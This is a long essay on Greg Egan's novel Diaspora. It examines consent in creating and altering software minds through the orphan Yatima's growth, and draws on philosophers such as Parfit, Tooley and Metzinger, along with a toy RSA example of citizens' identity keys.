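# Consent, Citizenship and Self-Modification in Greg Egan's Diaspora

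## The novel and its three kinds of people

*Diaspora* is a science fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. It begins in 2975, when most people are software living inside computers, while small minorities keep biological bodies or inhabit robots. Its characters can copy themselves, raise children from program code and edit their own values. Most of the book is about physics and a very long voyage, but its people also make and alter minds and bargain with people of other kinds. In each case, someone gives consent, withholds it or cannot do either.

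In Russell Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997), Egan dated the British edition of *Diaspora*, from the Orion imprint Millennium, to 15 September 1997. The magazine *Interzone* printed the first chapter separately that month as *Orphanogenesis* (1997), which is now free to read on his website. HarperPrism published the American edition on 1 February 1998, according to the *Kirkus Reviews* notice of the novel. Translations into eight languages appeared between 1999 and 2019.

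One chapter of the novel's interstellar voyage first appeared as a story, "Wang's Carpets", which Egan's *Works Online* lists in *New Legends*, an anthology Greg Bear edited in 1995. Egan made only minor changes to the story for the novel, and it was in print two years before the chapters about the society that sends out the voyage. The title refers to the mathematician Hao Wang, who studied square tiles with coloured edges, and to alien organisms in the story whose bodies embody such tiles. The *SF Encyclopedia* entry *Egan, Greg* lists *Diaspora* as the last volume of a "Subjective Cosmology" sequence. Egan denies that any such series exists, and readers don't need to know his earlier books to follow the novel.

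In 2975 a program in Konishi polis, one of the computer communities, creates Yatima, a citizen without parents, who befriends three other citizens, Inoshiro, Blanca and Gabriel. Yatima and Inoshiro borrow two abandoned robot bodies and visit a community of biological humans near the ruins of Atlanta, where they meet Orlando Venetti and his partner Liana Zabini. Twenty-one years later Karpal, an astronomer with a robot body who lives on the Moon, finds that a nearby pair of neutron stars is about to collide, about seven million years earlier than predicted. Yatima and Inoshiro return to Atlanta to warn the people there, many of whom distrust the warning. The radiation wrecks the Earth's biosphere, and rescuers bring some of the survivors, including Orlando, into the polises as software. Inoshiro, shaken by the deaths, installs a set of values under which the physical world no longer matters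 to ver. Yatima moves to another polis, Carter-Zimmerman, whose citizens study the physical universe and want to know why their physics failed to predict the collision. In the diaspora of the title, Carter-Zimmerman then makes a thousand copies of itself, citizens included, and launches them towards the stars in all directions.

### Citizens, fleshers and gleisners

One scene in chapter 1 involves all three kinds of people. A crowd of software people gathers in a simulated patch of space to watch a team of robots use a laser to nudge an asteroid off its course, because it might otherwise hit the Earth in three hundred thousand years. Inoshiro jokes that if the laser slips, the biological humans on Earth will die in pain, then reassures the young Yatima that "we're backed-up all over the solar system."

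The software people are called citizens. A polis is a computer that hosts a community of them, and together the polises form the Coalition of Polises. The hardware of Konishi polis lies two hundred metres beneath the Siberian tundra, and cables and satellites link it to the other polises and to probes around every planet. Citizens meet in shared virtual places called scapes, where they appear as icons of their own design. Inoshiro's icon has pewter-grey skin, Gabriel's has golden-brown fur, and Blanca's is a plain black silhouette. Each polis has its own character. Konishi favours mathematics and abstract thought and takes little interest in the outside world, while Ashton-Laval favours art and Carter-Zimmerman favours physics.

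Some of the citizens in *Diaspora* began life as biological humans, and others descend from people who did. Even an orphan such as Yatima, who has no parents, grows from a string of code whose first versions the founders of Konishi translated from human DNA. *Publishers Weekly*, reviewing the novel, called the citizens "disembodied but self-aware artificial intelligences", which is accurate about what they run on but misleading about their origins. Egan told Farr that conscious software makes up "a major branch of our descendants".

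The Introdus, the mass movement of humans into the polises that began in the late 21st century, divided this branch from the others. Virus-sized machines destroy the body by taking it apart, recording the state of the brain while converting it into a molecular computer that carries on the same mind. In chapter 1 the unfinished Yatima, browsing the polis library at random, sees an image of a grey swarm of these machines dismantling a calm, naked figure, and understands nothing of it. By 2975 most of humanity has migrated this way. A few of the original migrants are still alive, including Hermann, who has reworked vis own personality so often that ve describes verself as vis own great-great-grandchild.

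Fleshers are the people who stayed biological. Those with unmodified genes are called statics. The rest are exuberants, whose ancestors changed their genes to resist disease, live longer, become more intelligent or live in the sea. Over the centuries these changes have diverged so far that some groups of exuberants can no longer understand one another, and there is no single flesher civilisation.

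Gleisners are also software, but each lives in a human-shaped robot body and keeps to the pace of the physical world. Their name comes from the corporation that designed the bodies. Most live in space, especially in the asteroid belt. They think the citizens have drifted too far from reality, and many citizens find the gleisners' plans to colonise other stars childish. Because gleisners and citizens are both software, they can switch between the two ways of life fairly easily. Yatima and Inoshiro use gleisner bodies for their trip to Atlanta, and Karpal later gives up his robot body to join Carter-Zimmerman. A flesher who wants to become a citizen has to give up the body permanently, so consenting to the change is a much more serious decision.

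Most citizens have no gender, and Egan refers to them as *ve* (he or she), *ver* (him or her) and *vis* (his or her), with the reflexive *verself*. The New Zealand novelist Keri Hulme used these pronouns before him. Gabriel is "he" because he has chosen to be male, which other citizens think eccentric. In a January 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe for the online magazine *noise!*, Egan said that science fiction had hardly begun to explore doing away with gender altogether. In the first chapter, he calls the orphan's mind "it" while it is still growing, and "ve" once it becomes aware of itself and so becomes a citizen.

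### Polis time

Citizens think about 800 times faster than fleshers. This affects nearly all their dealings with each other and makes ages in the novel hard to interpret without some arithmetic.

The polises count time in tau. One tau is exactly one millisecond, which can be worked out from the chapter headings, where Egan gives dates both in tau and by the ordinary calendar. Chapter 1 opens at 23 387 025 000 000 tau, on 15 May 2975 at 11:03:17.154. Chapter 3 opens at 23 387 545 324 947 tau, on 21 May at 11:35:22.101. The interval is 520,324,947 tau, or six days, 32 minutes and 4.947 seconds, which is 520,324.947 seconds.

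The chapter headings rule out another figure in circulation, 1.25 milliseconds per tau, which seems to come from dividing one second by 800 on the assumption that a tau is the time in which a citizen experiences one second. Inoshiro's remark about the asteroid is also evidence against it. Ve equates three hundred thousand years with ten thousand teratau (a teratau is a million million tau), which gives 0.95 milliseconds per tau, close enough for round numbers. At 1.25 milliseconds per tau, ten thousand teratau would be nearly four hundred thousand years.

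A tau lasts one millisecond when the story opens, but it must have been longer in earlier centuries, when the hardware was slower. The polises' clock started on 1 January 2065, and 910 years have passed by chapter 1. At one millisecond per tau, the count at the head of that chapter would amount to only 741 years.

With a millisecond to the tau and a speed of 800, the units that turn up in the novel convert as follows.

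| Unit | Time outside the polis | Experience of a citizen at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tau | 1 millisecond | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 kilotau | 1 second | about 13 minutes |
| 1 megatau | about 17 minutes | about 9 days |
| 1 gigatau | about 11.6 days | about 25 years |
| 1 teratau | about 32 years | about 25,000 years |

By this reckoning, Yatima is six days old in flesher time when ve visits Atlanta, but has lived through about 13 years. Growth in the womb is just as quick. The orphan has a vocabulary of ten thousand words when it is almost half a megatau old, a little over eight minutes after the start, but does not yet know that it exists.

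This speed is a maximum, and citizens can run as slowly as they like. Those of Lokhande polis run so slowly that they can watch continents drift. Anyone who wants to talk to a flesher also has to slow down, because at full speed a five-second sentence would seem to last more than an hour. In Chapter 1, the orphan comes across a live picture from a drone approaching some lions on the savanna. The picture seems frozen compared with the recordings in the library, and the orphan moves on after a few tau. A citizen who never slowed down would experience nearly 17,000 years in the twenty-one years between the two visits to Atlanta.

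### What Egan has said about the book

Egan explains his aims most fully in his interview with O'Keeffe. In his earlier novel *Permutation City* (1994), people are only beginning to run copies of their minds as software, and they find the process difficult and traumatic. By the time *Diaspora* begins, a whole civilisation has lived that way for nine hundred years. Egan wanted to show it through an insider who finds it normal, without characters having a crisis every few pages because they are "only software". He accepted that this might put readers off, since people who have no trouble being software can be more disturbing than people who do.

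This choice makes the book less helpful to readers with questions about ethics, because characters who take copying and self-editing for granted seldom stop to defend them. In a 1998 interview with Carlos Pavón for the Spanish magazine *Gigamesh*, Egan said one reviewer had complained that the novel did not go into the philosophical issues of copying personalities. He granted that the complaint might be reasonable, because every novel has to stand alone, but he had explored those issues in other stories and saw little point in repeating himself. Readers therefore have to draw the arguments for and against what people do in *Diaspora* largely from its events and from philosophers who have written about similar cases.

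He was more definite about altering minds. He told O'Keeffe that human nature is "a physical thing" and that in the long run people will change it as far as they wish. He told Pavón that nobody with the power to reshape themselves would spend centuries imitating present-day humans, and that a writer who pretends otherwise is not being honest about the future. He also said that the novel shows dangers in two directions, since a life of pure abstraction that ignores the external world is perilous, but abstraction can also be the key to understanding that world. In a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford, more than a decade after publication, he still called the novel's ideas about how software people could manipulate themselves "logically unavoidable".

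The book is not a programme, and Egan told Blackford that he disagrees with much of the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to go beyond present human limits. He thought many of them confuse ideas good enough for fiction with things that are practical or close at hand. If cheap uploading arrived within ten years, he said, the upheaval could easily cause more bloodshed than occurs in an ordinary century. In another interview that year, he told David Conyers that he hates the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings we could not understand, and that he would rather stress how much of what people want is the same across eras.

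Egan also expected real software to become conscious within his lifetime, and he told O'Keeffe he feared that people might create a conscious program without knowing it and cause it a great deal of suffering. He imagined researchers replacing laboratory animals with simulations that turn out to feel just as much pain. Konishi polis partly addresses this problem with a formal definition of self-awareness and a program that checks each growing mind against it. Much then depends on the definition, because a mind that meets it is safe from any interference it hasn't agreed to, while one that has not yet met it can be halted for good.

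The novel's cases thus raise the questions of who consents when a mind is made and who consents when one is changed. A new person cannot consent to being made because they do not exist yet, so the decision falls to parents, to a community or, for an orphan like Yatima, to a program following rules that others wrote. In Konishi, consent to changing an existing mind must always come from the citizen concerned, even one whose mind is too damaged to ask for help.

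## How Yatima is grown without parents or consent

The conceptory is a non-sentient program, as old as Konishi polis, that creates the polis's new citizens. Citizens mostly use it to have children, who may have one parent, two or twenty. About once every teratau, or roughly 32 years, it also creates an orphan, a citizen with no parents. The polis clock had counted a little over 23 teratau when the conceptory began to grow Yatima, so at that rate Konishi has had about two dozen orphans in nine centuries.

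No citizen asks for an orphan or picks its traits. The conceptory creates orphans because it must test which changes to a mind are safe. Most of the novel's first chapter describes how it makes one.

### The mind seed

The conceptory grows every citizen born in Konishi from a mind seed, which is a string of code. The founders translated the first seeds from human DNA using Shaper, a programming language they invented to imitate the way an embryo's brain develops. The translation kept the broad functions of genes but dropped much of the biochemistry, so it lost some of the variety in the human genome. It also made the old maps of human genes useless, so nobody could be sure that a change to a seed was safe until the conceptory had tried it.

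A seed has a billion fields, each holding a six-bit code with 64 possible values. A few dozen codes in a row form a shaper, a small subprogram that builds part of the mind, and a seed contains about fifteen million shapers. Egan seems to have copied the proportions from biology. Three letters of DNA, with four possible values each, also allow 64 combinations, and a billion triplets make three billion letters, about the length of the human genome.

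The conceptory treats a field differently depending on what it has learnt about it.

- Infrastructure fields build the architecture that all citizens share. As far as anyone knows, only one code in each of them leads to a working mind.
- Trait fields accept several codes, and the conceptory knows what each one does. Some affect temperament or artistic taste, and others matter less than the creases on a person's palm.
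- Indeterminate fields hold the only code that the conceptory has ever tried there. Nobody knows what the other 63 would do.

To make an orphan, the conceptory chooses at random among the safe codes for the trait fields, since there are no parents to please. It then picks a thousand indeterminate fields and chooses their codes at random too. These thousand fields make up only a millionth of Yatima's seed, though Egan calls the seed "randomly mutated" in his synopsis of the novel.

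Even so, a thousand fields with 64 possible codes each allow 64^1000 combinations, or about 10^1806. The conceptory would need at least 63 orphans to try each of the 63 unknown codes once in every one of those fields. At the usual rate, that would take about two thousand years and still cover almost none of the combinations.

### Why no one can test a seed first

The conceptory usually can't predict what an untried code will do, because fifteen million shapers affect one another as the mind grows. In most cases, the only reliable method is to run every computation the seed would run. But a Konishi mind is a computation, so doing this creates the mind.

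Egan returned to this point in 2007 while answering readers' questions about *Permutation City*, where a character skips a software copy of himself ahead by ten seconds and fills in the gap afterwards. He admitted in *The Dust Theory* that the skip was almost certainly impossible, since no one could find the later state without computing thousands of states in between. A reader told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that can sometimes jump over huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simulation where simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. Egan doubted that a similar method would work efficiently for a simulated human body, because Hashlife gives little help with patterns that perform complex computations.

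Konishi cannot harmlessly test a new mind in simulation, the way an engineer tests a model of a bridge. A simulation of a child detailed enough to show that the child will suffer already contains a suffering child. Konishi could avoid the problem by never using an untried code, but its founders thought that a polis without new kinds of mind would stagnate. They also thought that reckless changes to seeds would endanger every child's sanity, so they chose to try a few changes at a time and have the conceptory monitor the results.

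### Growth in the womb

The womb is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer and runs the seed's instructions. At the start its memory is blank apart from one copy of the seed. The first shaper fills the blank space with a regular wave of numbers, like rows of identical sand dunes. More waves cross it at other angles, and by the fortieth the pattern is irregular. The womb then scatters a hundred copies of the seed across it.

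These copies are identical but have different surroundings. One instruction makes the womb jump ahead in each copy to the field beside a certain pattern in the nearby data. Because the pattern's position differs near each copy, the womb starts running different parts of the seed in different places, and each place begins to grow into a different region of the mind. Egan took the technique from embryology. The cells of a flower bud all carry the same genes, and chemical signals around them determine whether they become petals or stamens.

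The cycle repeats on finer scales. By the eighth iteration, the womb holds a hundred trillion copies of the seed, and some of them have stopped building and started sending streams of pulses through the unfinished networks. The shapers keep the junctions where enough pulses arrive together and remove most of the others. The pulses are meaningless, but any signal is enough to wire up the basic machinery of thought.

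Other polises often assemble new citizens from standard parts. Konishi grows them instead, because parts that develop together adjust to each other and rarely clash. This also makes a fault hard to fix later, since a repaired part may no longer fit the rest.

By the two-hundredth iteration the psychoblast, as Egan calls the embryonic mind, has channels for images and words. It begins requesting data at random, gets thousands of error messages and finally reaches the polis library, which returns a picture of a lion and the word for it. It requests the same picture over and over until its response wears off. From then on it has two competing drives, towards new things and towards repeating patterns, and it learns by balancing them.

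Around the five-hundredth iteration, the orphan has ten thousand detectors for particular words and images. These form links, so that a lion's shape prepares the mind for the word "lion" and for the sight of a chase, and the orphan begins to expect things. By the thousandth iteration it has symbols, which can trigger each other when no lion is in view. By the two-thousandth, the symbols compete to control its output. That output loops back into its input, so it hears itself think "Lion chasing antelope." It has memory, expectations and what Egan calls "a simple stream of consciousness", but it has no idea that it exists.

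### From imitation to self-awareness

Soon after the five-thousandth iteration, another part of the mind switches on and starts looking for someone who will respond, which the library never does. The orphan moves between polises and planets until it finds a public square in Konishi, where it shouts "People!" at the citizens. Some say "Hello, orphan" and turn away, and others ignore it. Inoshiro, Gabriel and Blanca stay longer, partly because the orphan annoys Inoshiro by copying vis appearance and identity tag.

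The citizens play a naming game with the orphan, in which one points at another and the others supply the name. When Gabriel points at the orphan, it moves its viewpoint back to see what he means, and sees its own icon for the first time. It takes this icon for a fourth citizen, an odd one who always does what the orphan intends. Its symbol for this citizen therefore comes to include the orphan's own goals and mental images.

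The orphan's symbol for Inoshiro copies these structures, and at first the orphan expects Inoshiro to do whatever the orphan wants. Inoshiro never does, so the symbol's connection to the orphan's wishes fades and leaves a rough model of a separate mind. The orphan so learns that others have thoughts before it realises that it has any itself.

Blanca has explained that orphans name themselves, and the orphan takes its name by repeating a phrase from a library scene in which a man picks up a lion cub beside its dead mother and calls it "Poor little Yatima." The name is Swahili for "orphan".

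Blanca then invites the orphan to watch the robots push the asteroid off course. The orphan refuses because it wants to play. Blanca invents a game of chase that teaches it to jump between scapes, then asks again whether it would like to see Inoshiro and Gabriel. The orphan only repeats "Gabriel!", which Blanca takes as a yes. When Inoshiro hears how it got there, ve asks whether Blanca kidnapped it. The friends are joking, but Blanca has asked for consent from a mind that doesn't yet count as a person.

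At the asteroid, the orphan flies in front of the rock to show the crowd that it is moving in a straight line. Then the laser fires and the rock shifts slightly. The crowd had been waiting for this, and the orphan realises it was wrong about what the others knew. Gabriel asks why Inoshiro thinks it flew with the asteroid, and it answers that it doesn't know what Inoshiro thinks. Yatima is the only one of the four whose thoughts it knows for certain. Its model of Yatima's beliefs has become a duplicate of its own beliefs, so its mind discards the duplicate and joins the two, and Yatima says, "I know what I'm thinking."

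The conceptory repeatedly compares the orphan's mind with the polis's definition of self-awareness, and at the 5,023rd check the mind meets every criterion. The conceptory then halts the womb and gives Yatima a digital signature and control of the womb. The womb becomes Yatima's exoself, which only ve can reprogram.

Yatima becomes self-aware with a lot of help from three citizens who are passing the time. Nobody has the job of bringing ver up, and at one point Inoshiro demands that someone else do the babysitting. An orphan whom everyone ignored might take longer to become self-aware, and would spend that time without any of the protections citizens have.

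### No one to ask

Someone who does not exist cannot agree to anything, so nobody consents to being made. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why it is hard to turn this into a complaint. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. McMahan uses the same reasoning in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, where he says that a child conceived at another time would come from a different egg and sperm, which is enough to make it a different person. If the girl's child has a life worth living, her decision to have it early hasn't made it worse off than it would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

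If the conceptory had drawn different random numbers, another citizen would have existed in Yatima's place. Yatima therefore can't say that ve would have been better off with different numbers, which seems to protect the conceptory from blame.

A narrower complaint might still work. Suppose the conceptory had kept all of Yatima's trait codes and left the thousand indeterminate fields at their tried values. The result would share all but a millionth of Yatima's seed and might still be Yatima, with a slightly different mind, just as someone might be the same person if their parents had edited one gene in the embryo. If so, Yatima could say that the conceptory exposed *ver* to a danger it could have spared ver. Whether this is right depends on how much those thousand fields change a mind, which the conceptory made Yatima partly to find out.

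Parfit's argument is also weaker where a life is so bad that it isn't worth living. Lawyers call it "wrongful life" when a child sues over being born into such a condition. McMahan accepts that a better life would have gone to a different child, but the child who exists still has a life that is bad for it. Konishi's founders feared that their own children would have such lives.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin goes further in "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999). She imagines a rich man who flies over an island dropping cubes of gold on people he can't consult. One cube breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth far more to him than an unbroken arm, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has still wronged him. In her view, we may harm people without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, but not merely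 to give them an extra benefit. Creating a person can only be an extra benefit, because someone who doesn't exist isn't in danger and doesn't need a life. All lives contain serious harms, so parents impose them on a child who never agreed to them.

Shiffrin wants parents to bear more responsibility for the burdens they impose, including legal liability in more cases, but she does not conclude that having children is always wrong. The philosopher David DeGrazia, who set out a similar argument in *Creation Ethics* (2012), weighs the harm against other considerations, especially people's freedom to decide whether to have children.

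That defence is much weaker for an orphan. Nobody in Konishi longs for this child or would miss it if the conceptory never made it. The citizens have a general interest in new kinds of mind, but this weighs less against Shiffrin's objection than a couple's wish for a family.

Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, focused on duty instead of harm, because they thought children could seldom meet the strict conditions for showing that their own existence had harmed them. They proposed a principle of parental responsibility, under which it can be wrong and unfair to have children in very bad conditions even if the children's lives are worth living. This avoids Parfit's problem, since parents can fail in a duty without making any particular child worse off. But the principle assumes that there are parents, and an orphan has only a program, which cannot have duties,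 and the citizens who wrote the program's instructions. If anyone in Konishi owes Yatima a decent start in life, it must be the citizens as a group.

### An experiment for later parents

The conceptory records how each orphan's random codes affect the growing mind. When a code turns out to be harmless, later parents have one more trait to choose from or leave to chance. The orphan bears the risk that an untested code will be harmful, while later parents and their children benefit from the results.

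The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on human beings, forbids something close to the way Yatima is created. Under the code, new knowledge never takes precedence over the rights and interests of participants. If a participant cannot consent, researchers must ask a legal representative, and an orphan like Yatima has none.

The comparison isn't exact, because a patient in a trial was alive before it and would have gone on living without it, while the orphan's life begins with the experiment. Every human child is also a test of something new, since each is born with roughly 60 to 70 small mutations that neither parent had. Most do nothing, and people don't usually call parents reckless for passing them on. Yatima has about fifteen times as many untried changes, all of them deliberate.

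It matters that the conceptory makes these changes deliberately. Human parents can't prevent new mutations, but the conceptory could leave every indeterminate field alone. Konishi could also spread the risk by giving each child a handful of untried codes instead of giving an orphan a thousand. Egan says only that chance plays some part in making children who have parents, so perhaps the polis does a little of this already. But parents asked to accept untested changes in their own child might well refuse, while nobody can refuse on an orphan's behalf.

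An orphan who turns out well may be glad to exist, but that is weak evidence that the experiment was fair, even if some people would count it as a kind of consent after the fact. The conceptory ends orphans that seem to be going wrong before they can have an opinion, and a citizen who went mad later might be unable to express one.

### Ending a mind that does not know itself

Until a psychoblast passes the test of self-awareness, the conceptory can permanently stop its growth, and is instructed to do so at the first sign of a fault. This never happens to Yatima, whose untried codes appear to do no harm, but the rule applies up to the 5,023rd check. By then the orphan has a name, three friends and favourite games, and can complain "I wanted to play a new game!", though Egan remarks that its use of "I" is only grammar.

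The strongest support for Konishi's rule comes from an argument about abortion. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) argued that something has a serious right to life only if it understands what it is to be a self, a single subject whose experiences and thoughts continue over time, and believes that it is one. Tooley concluded that newborn babies do not have a right to life, but that some adult animals may.

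Tooley argues that a right to something depends on wanting it, or at least on being able to want it. If I ask you to smash my watch, you don't violate my right to it by doing so, because the right only obliges others to leave the watch alone if I want to keep it. A right to life protects the continued existence of a subject of experiences. A being with no idea of itself as such a subject can't want to continue existing as one, and so can't have the right.

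By this reasoning, the half-megatau psychoblast has no right to life, despite its stream of consciousness, because it can want another picture of a lion but cannot want to go on existing. Tooley also answers the objection that growth is gradual and any cut-off must be arbitrary. He thought that once people have settled which property matters, they can look for the point at which it appears. Konishi can do this far more precisely than a doctor could, because the conceptory examines the whole structure of the mind as it grows.

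Konishi's test may still differ from Tooley's, which requires a self that continues through time. Egan never lists the polis's criteria, and the thought that completes the test, "I know what I'm thinking", concerns only the present moment. Yatima probably has such a self too, since ve has followed the "fourth citizen" through many visits to the square, but a mind could know its own thoughts without any notion of a future.

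A natural objection to ending a healthy psychoblast is that it is about to become a person. Tooley replied with a thought experiment in which an injection would give a kitten a brain like a human's. He argued that nobody would have a duty to give the injection, and that stopping the process before the kitten became a person would be no worse than never giving it. The philosopher Don Marquis disagreed in "Why Abortion Is Immoral" (1989), arguing that killing is wrong because it takes away a valuable future. For Marquis, ending a healthy psychoblast would be about as bad as killing Yatima a week later, though he could accept ending one whose future held only madness.

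An early passage in Tooley's article counts against Konishi. Tooley thought it was seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour, but not to kill one. A kitten can therefore have a right not to suffer without having a right to life. If the psychoblast can suffer, it also has a right not to suffer, and the people responsible for it must care about how its growth feels as well as how it turns out.

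Other philosophers base moral standing on sentience, the capacity to feel. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) discusses the work of the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who starts from what he calls the Principle of Pathocentrism, which gives moral standing to all sentient beings and to nothing else. A psychoblast that gets bored and feels relief when somebody answers it would have moral standing long before it knew that it existed.

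Moral standing isn't the same as a right to life, though. Someone who cares only about suffering could accept halting the orphan painlessly. Tom Regan took a more demanding view in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), where he held that any "subject-of-a-life" has a value that forbids using it merely as a resource. He meant a being with beliefs, desires, memory, feelings and some sense of its own future, such as an adult dog. Shortly before its last check, the orphan has nearly all of these traits, and only the sense that the future is *its own* is doubtful.

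*A Book*, Call to Reason's review of the novel, objects that Egan makes self-awareness the foundation of consciousness. It quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that if he keeps a mental database of people, nothing prevents it from including an entry for himself. This describes quite well how the orphan comes to know itself, but the objection overlooks that the orphan is conscious thousands of iterations before it is self-aware. The citizens of Konishi are the ones who treat self-awareness as decisive, by making it the condition for citizenship. If self-knowledge is just one more entry in a database, it is harder to see why a mind should get no protection until it makes that entry and complete protection as soon as it does.

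### Konishi's reason for caution

The citizens have a practical reason for stopping faulty minds early. Once a psychoblast becomes a citizen, no one may alter its mind without its consent, and the deepest level of the polis software enforces this. A citizen who went insane could spend teratau (each about 25,000 years of experience at full speed) in confusion and pain, too damaged to ask for help or even to choose death.

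Repairing a psychoblast before it becomes a citizen is also unreliable. A small correction may clash with the rest of the mind. A large enough correction would work, but it would replace most of the psychoblast with pieces from earlier healthy minds, so the original would be gone anyway. The conceptory therefore ends the psychoblast rather than trying to repair it.

When a mind is clearly heading for centuries of misery, this is a good answer on almost any theory. Tooley would find no right to life that rules it out, and people who care about suffering would want to prevent the misery. Even Marquis would see no valuable future to protect.

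But the rule covers much more than those cases. The conceptory stops growth at the first sign of dysfunction, when nobody can know how bad the result would be. Some of the minds it ends might have had odd but happy lives. An orphan is also supposed to be new, but the conceptory judges it partly by whether its parts work as expected, so it is likely to discard some of the unfamiliar minds it is meant to find.

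Konishi can reply that missing a fault is worse than a false alarm, since it could mean tens of thousands of years of pain. But citizens can live just as long in good health, so a false alarm could prevent an equally long happy life. Tooley and Marquis disagree about whether that counts as a loss *to the psychoblast*, and caution alone can't settle the question.

The citizens have also created part of the danger themselves. No one can help a damaged citizen, because Konishi's rule about consent has no exceptions, even for someone who can no longer give or refuse it. Human societies appoint guardians for such people. The conceptory could also presumably pause a faulty psychoblast, rather than grow it or end it, and keep the data until someone learnt how to repair it. It already stops the womb for a moment when Yatima becomes a citizen, with no ill effects. Egan doesn't say whether Konishi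 has considered storing faulty psychoblasts.

### Metzinger and the case against taking the risk

Growing an orphan cautiously does not settle whether the conceptory should have started. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in conscious suffering, if people build machines that can feel before understanding what makes such machines suffer. His argument applies quite directly to orphans, because the conceptory runs untried codes despite the known risk that some of them could damage a mind.

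Metzinger intended the ban to be replaced with finer rules as evidence accumulates, and the second part of his paper describes a process for doing this. Konishi has nine centuries of evidence about minds like its own. A polis that followed his reasoning might let parents use the trait codes it already understands but still forbid random choices in the indeterminate fields.

The orphan's growth also raises the question of whether a mind can learn without some unpleasant feeling. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* treats pain as a way of regulating behaviour and doubts that anything painless could do the same job. A growing restlessness regulates the orphan's behaviour in a milder way, driving it out of the library. When a citizen finally answers, the reply shuts off what Egan calls a "scream of boredom". Without the restlessness, the orphan might never have met anyone or become Yatima.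 It is unclear whether it *felt* the boredom as a person would, since Egan often uses words for feelings to describe simple parts of the mind.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), a reply to Metzinger, calls his argument unsound as it stands and says it rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. If the error is speaking of machines suffering as humans do, this may be a serious objection to banning research on present-day computers. It does not apply within the novel, because Egan assumes that software people have experiences.

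Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas's "Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research" (2025) is more permissive. It would allow organisations to develop conscious systems only if this helps people understand AI consciousness and prevent such systems from suffering, and only with effective measures to limit their suffering. Creating orphans is easier to justify under these conditions than under Metzinger's ban, because mapping the seed does help to keep later children sane and the conceptory watches each orphan closely. The measures to limit suffering are harder to defend, since the main one is to end the orphan.

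Egan later took a harsher view of making minds by trial and error. In *The Dust Theory*, he says his main regret about *Permutation City* is that he let characters evolve intelligent life in a simulated world without considering the harm to the creatures in it. He writes that anyone who really did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die in the process. He adds that it would be "an abomination" to breed, assess and kill millions of sentient programs to produce an AI. His later story "Crystal Nights" is about a software billionaire who does roughly this. Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a review of the story, describes the billionaire repeatedly adjusting his simulated universe to push its inhabitants towards language and mathematics while whole species die out.

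Konishi works on a much smaller scale, creating one orphan in a generation, and it doesn't make minds compete to survive. But it does vary them at random, assess them and end the ones that fail. Egan condemned doing this to *sentient* programs, and an orphan is conscious long before it knows that it exists. In chapter 1, the conceptory checks the growing mind for faults and self-awareness, but Egan never mentions a check for pain.

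## What citizenship protects: charters and the rule against altering another mind

When the orphan meets the last criterion for self-awareness, the conceptory stops the womb, and the mind inside it stops too. The conceptory alters the womb so that it can run on its own and take instructions from within. It then creates two very large numbers, one private and one public, and places them in the cypherclerk, a small part of the orphan's mind that was dormant until now. It sends a copy of the public number into the polis so that the polis can count its new citizen. Finally, the conceptory passes the womb, now Yatima's exoself, to the polis operating system and gives up all power over its contents.

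Egan compares the exoself to a cradle adrift on a stream, which nobody can sink except from inside.

Yatima already counts as self-aware when the conceptory installs the keys, so Konishi makes one last change to vis mind without asking ver. Konishi has little choice, because Yatima probably can't authorise anything until ve has the keys.

### How citizens prove who they are

Citizens can make their icons look like anything, so an icon's appearance doesn't prove whose it is. Each icon also gives off a tag that identifies its owner, but anyone can copy a tag. When the orphan copied Inoshiro's tag, Inoshiro angrily pointed out that the orphan couldn't answer a challenge to prove it was Inoshiro.

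Once Yatima has vis keys, Blanca challenges ver. Blanca scrambles a random number with Yatima's public key and sends the result, which only Yatima's private key can unscramble. Yatima's cypherclerk unscrambles it, scrambles the number with Blanca's public key and sends it back. If Blanca recovers the original number, ve knows ve is dealing with Yatima.

Egan doesn't name the method, but RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978, fits his description. It also works with numbers small enough to check on a calculator. Suppose Yatima's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and vis private key is 7. Blanca's public key is 51 and 3, and vis private key is 11.

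1. Blanca picks the number 4, cubes it to get 64 and divides by 33. The remainder is 31, which ve sends to Yatima.
2. Yatima's cypherclerk raises 31 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
3. The cypherclerk cubes 4 and divides by Blanca's 51. The remainder is 13, which it sends back.
4. Blanca raises 13 to the power of 11 and divides by 51. The remainder is 4, the number ve picked.

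An impostor would know 33 and 3, which are public, but not 7. With a key this small, the impostor could work out the 7 by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. Citizens' keys have millions of digits. The RSA keys in common use today have about 617, and nobody knows a practical way to break even those with an ordinary computer.

Yatima can use the same keys to sign a message. To sign the number 4, Yatima raises it to the power of 7, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16. Anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which shows that the signature came from someone who holds the private key.

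Egan doesn't describe how a citizen agrees to a change in vis own mind, but a signed instruction would be the obvious way. If citizens do it this way, the system has a weakness, because a signature shows who agreed but not whether they understood. Yatima's cypherclerk, for example, answers Blanca's challenge before Yatima has begun to wonder what it means. A confused citizen's signature would look exactly like a lucid one's, whereas a surgeon has to make sure that a patient understands an operation before accepting a signed consent form.

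### A rule without exceptions

Konishi's software prevents citizens from altering each other's minds without consent. Someone who wants to rewrite another citizen's memories has no way to do it, so the polis needs no police to catch ver and no judge to decide whether ve had a good reason. Most societies would rely on a law instead, and a law against assault works mainly by threatening to punish people afterwards.

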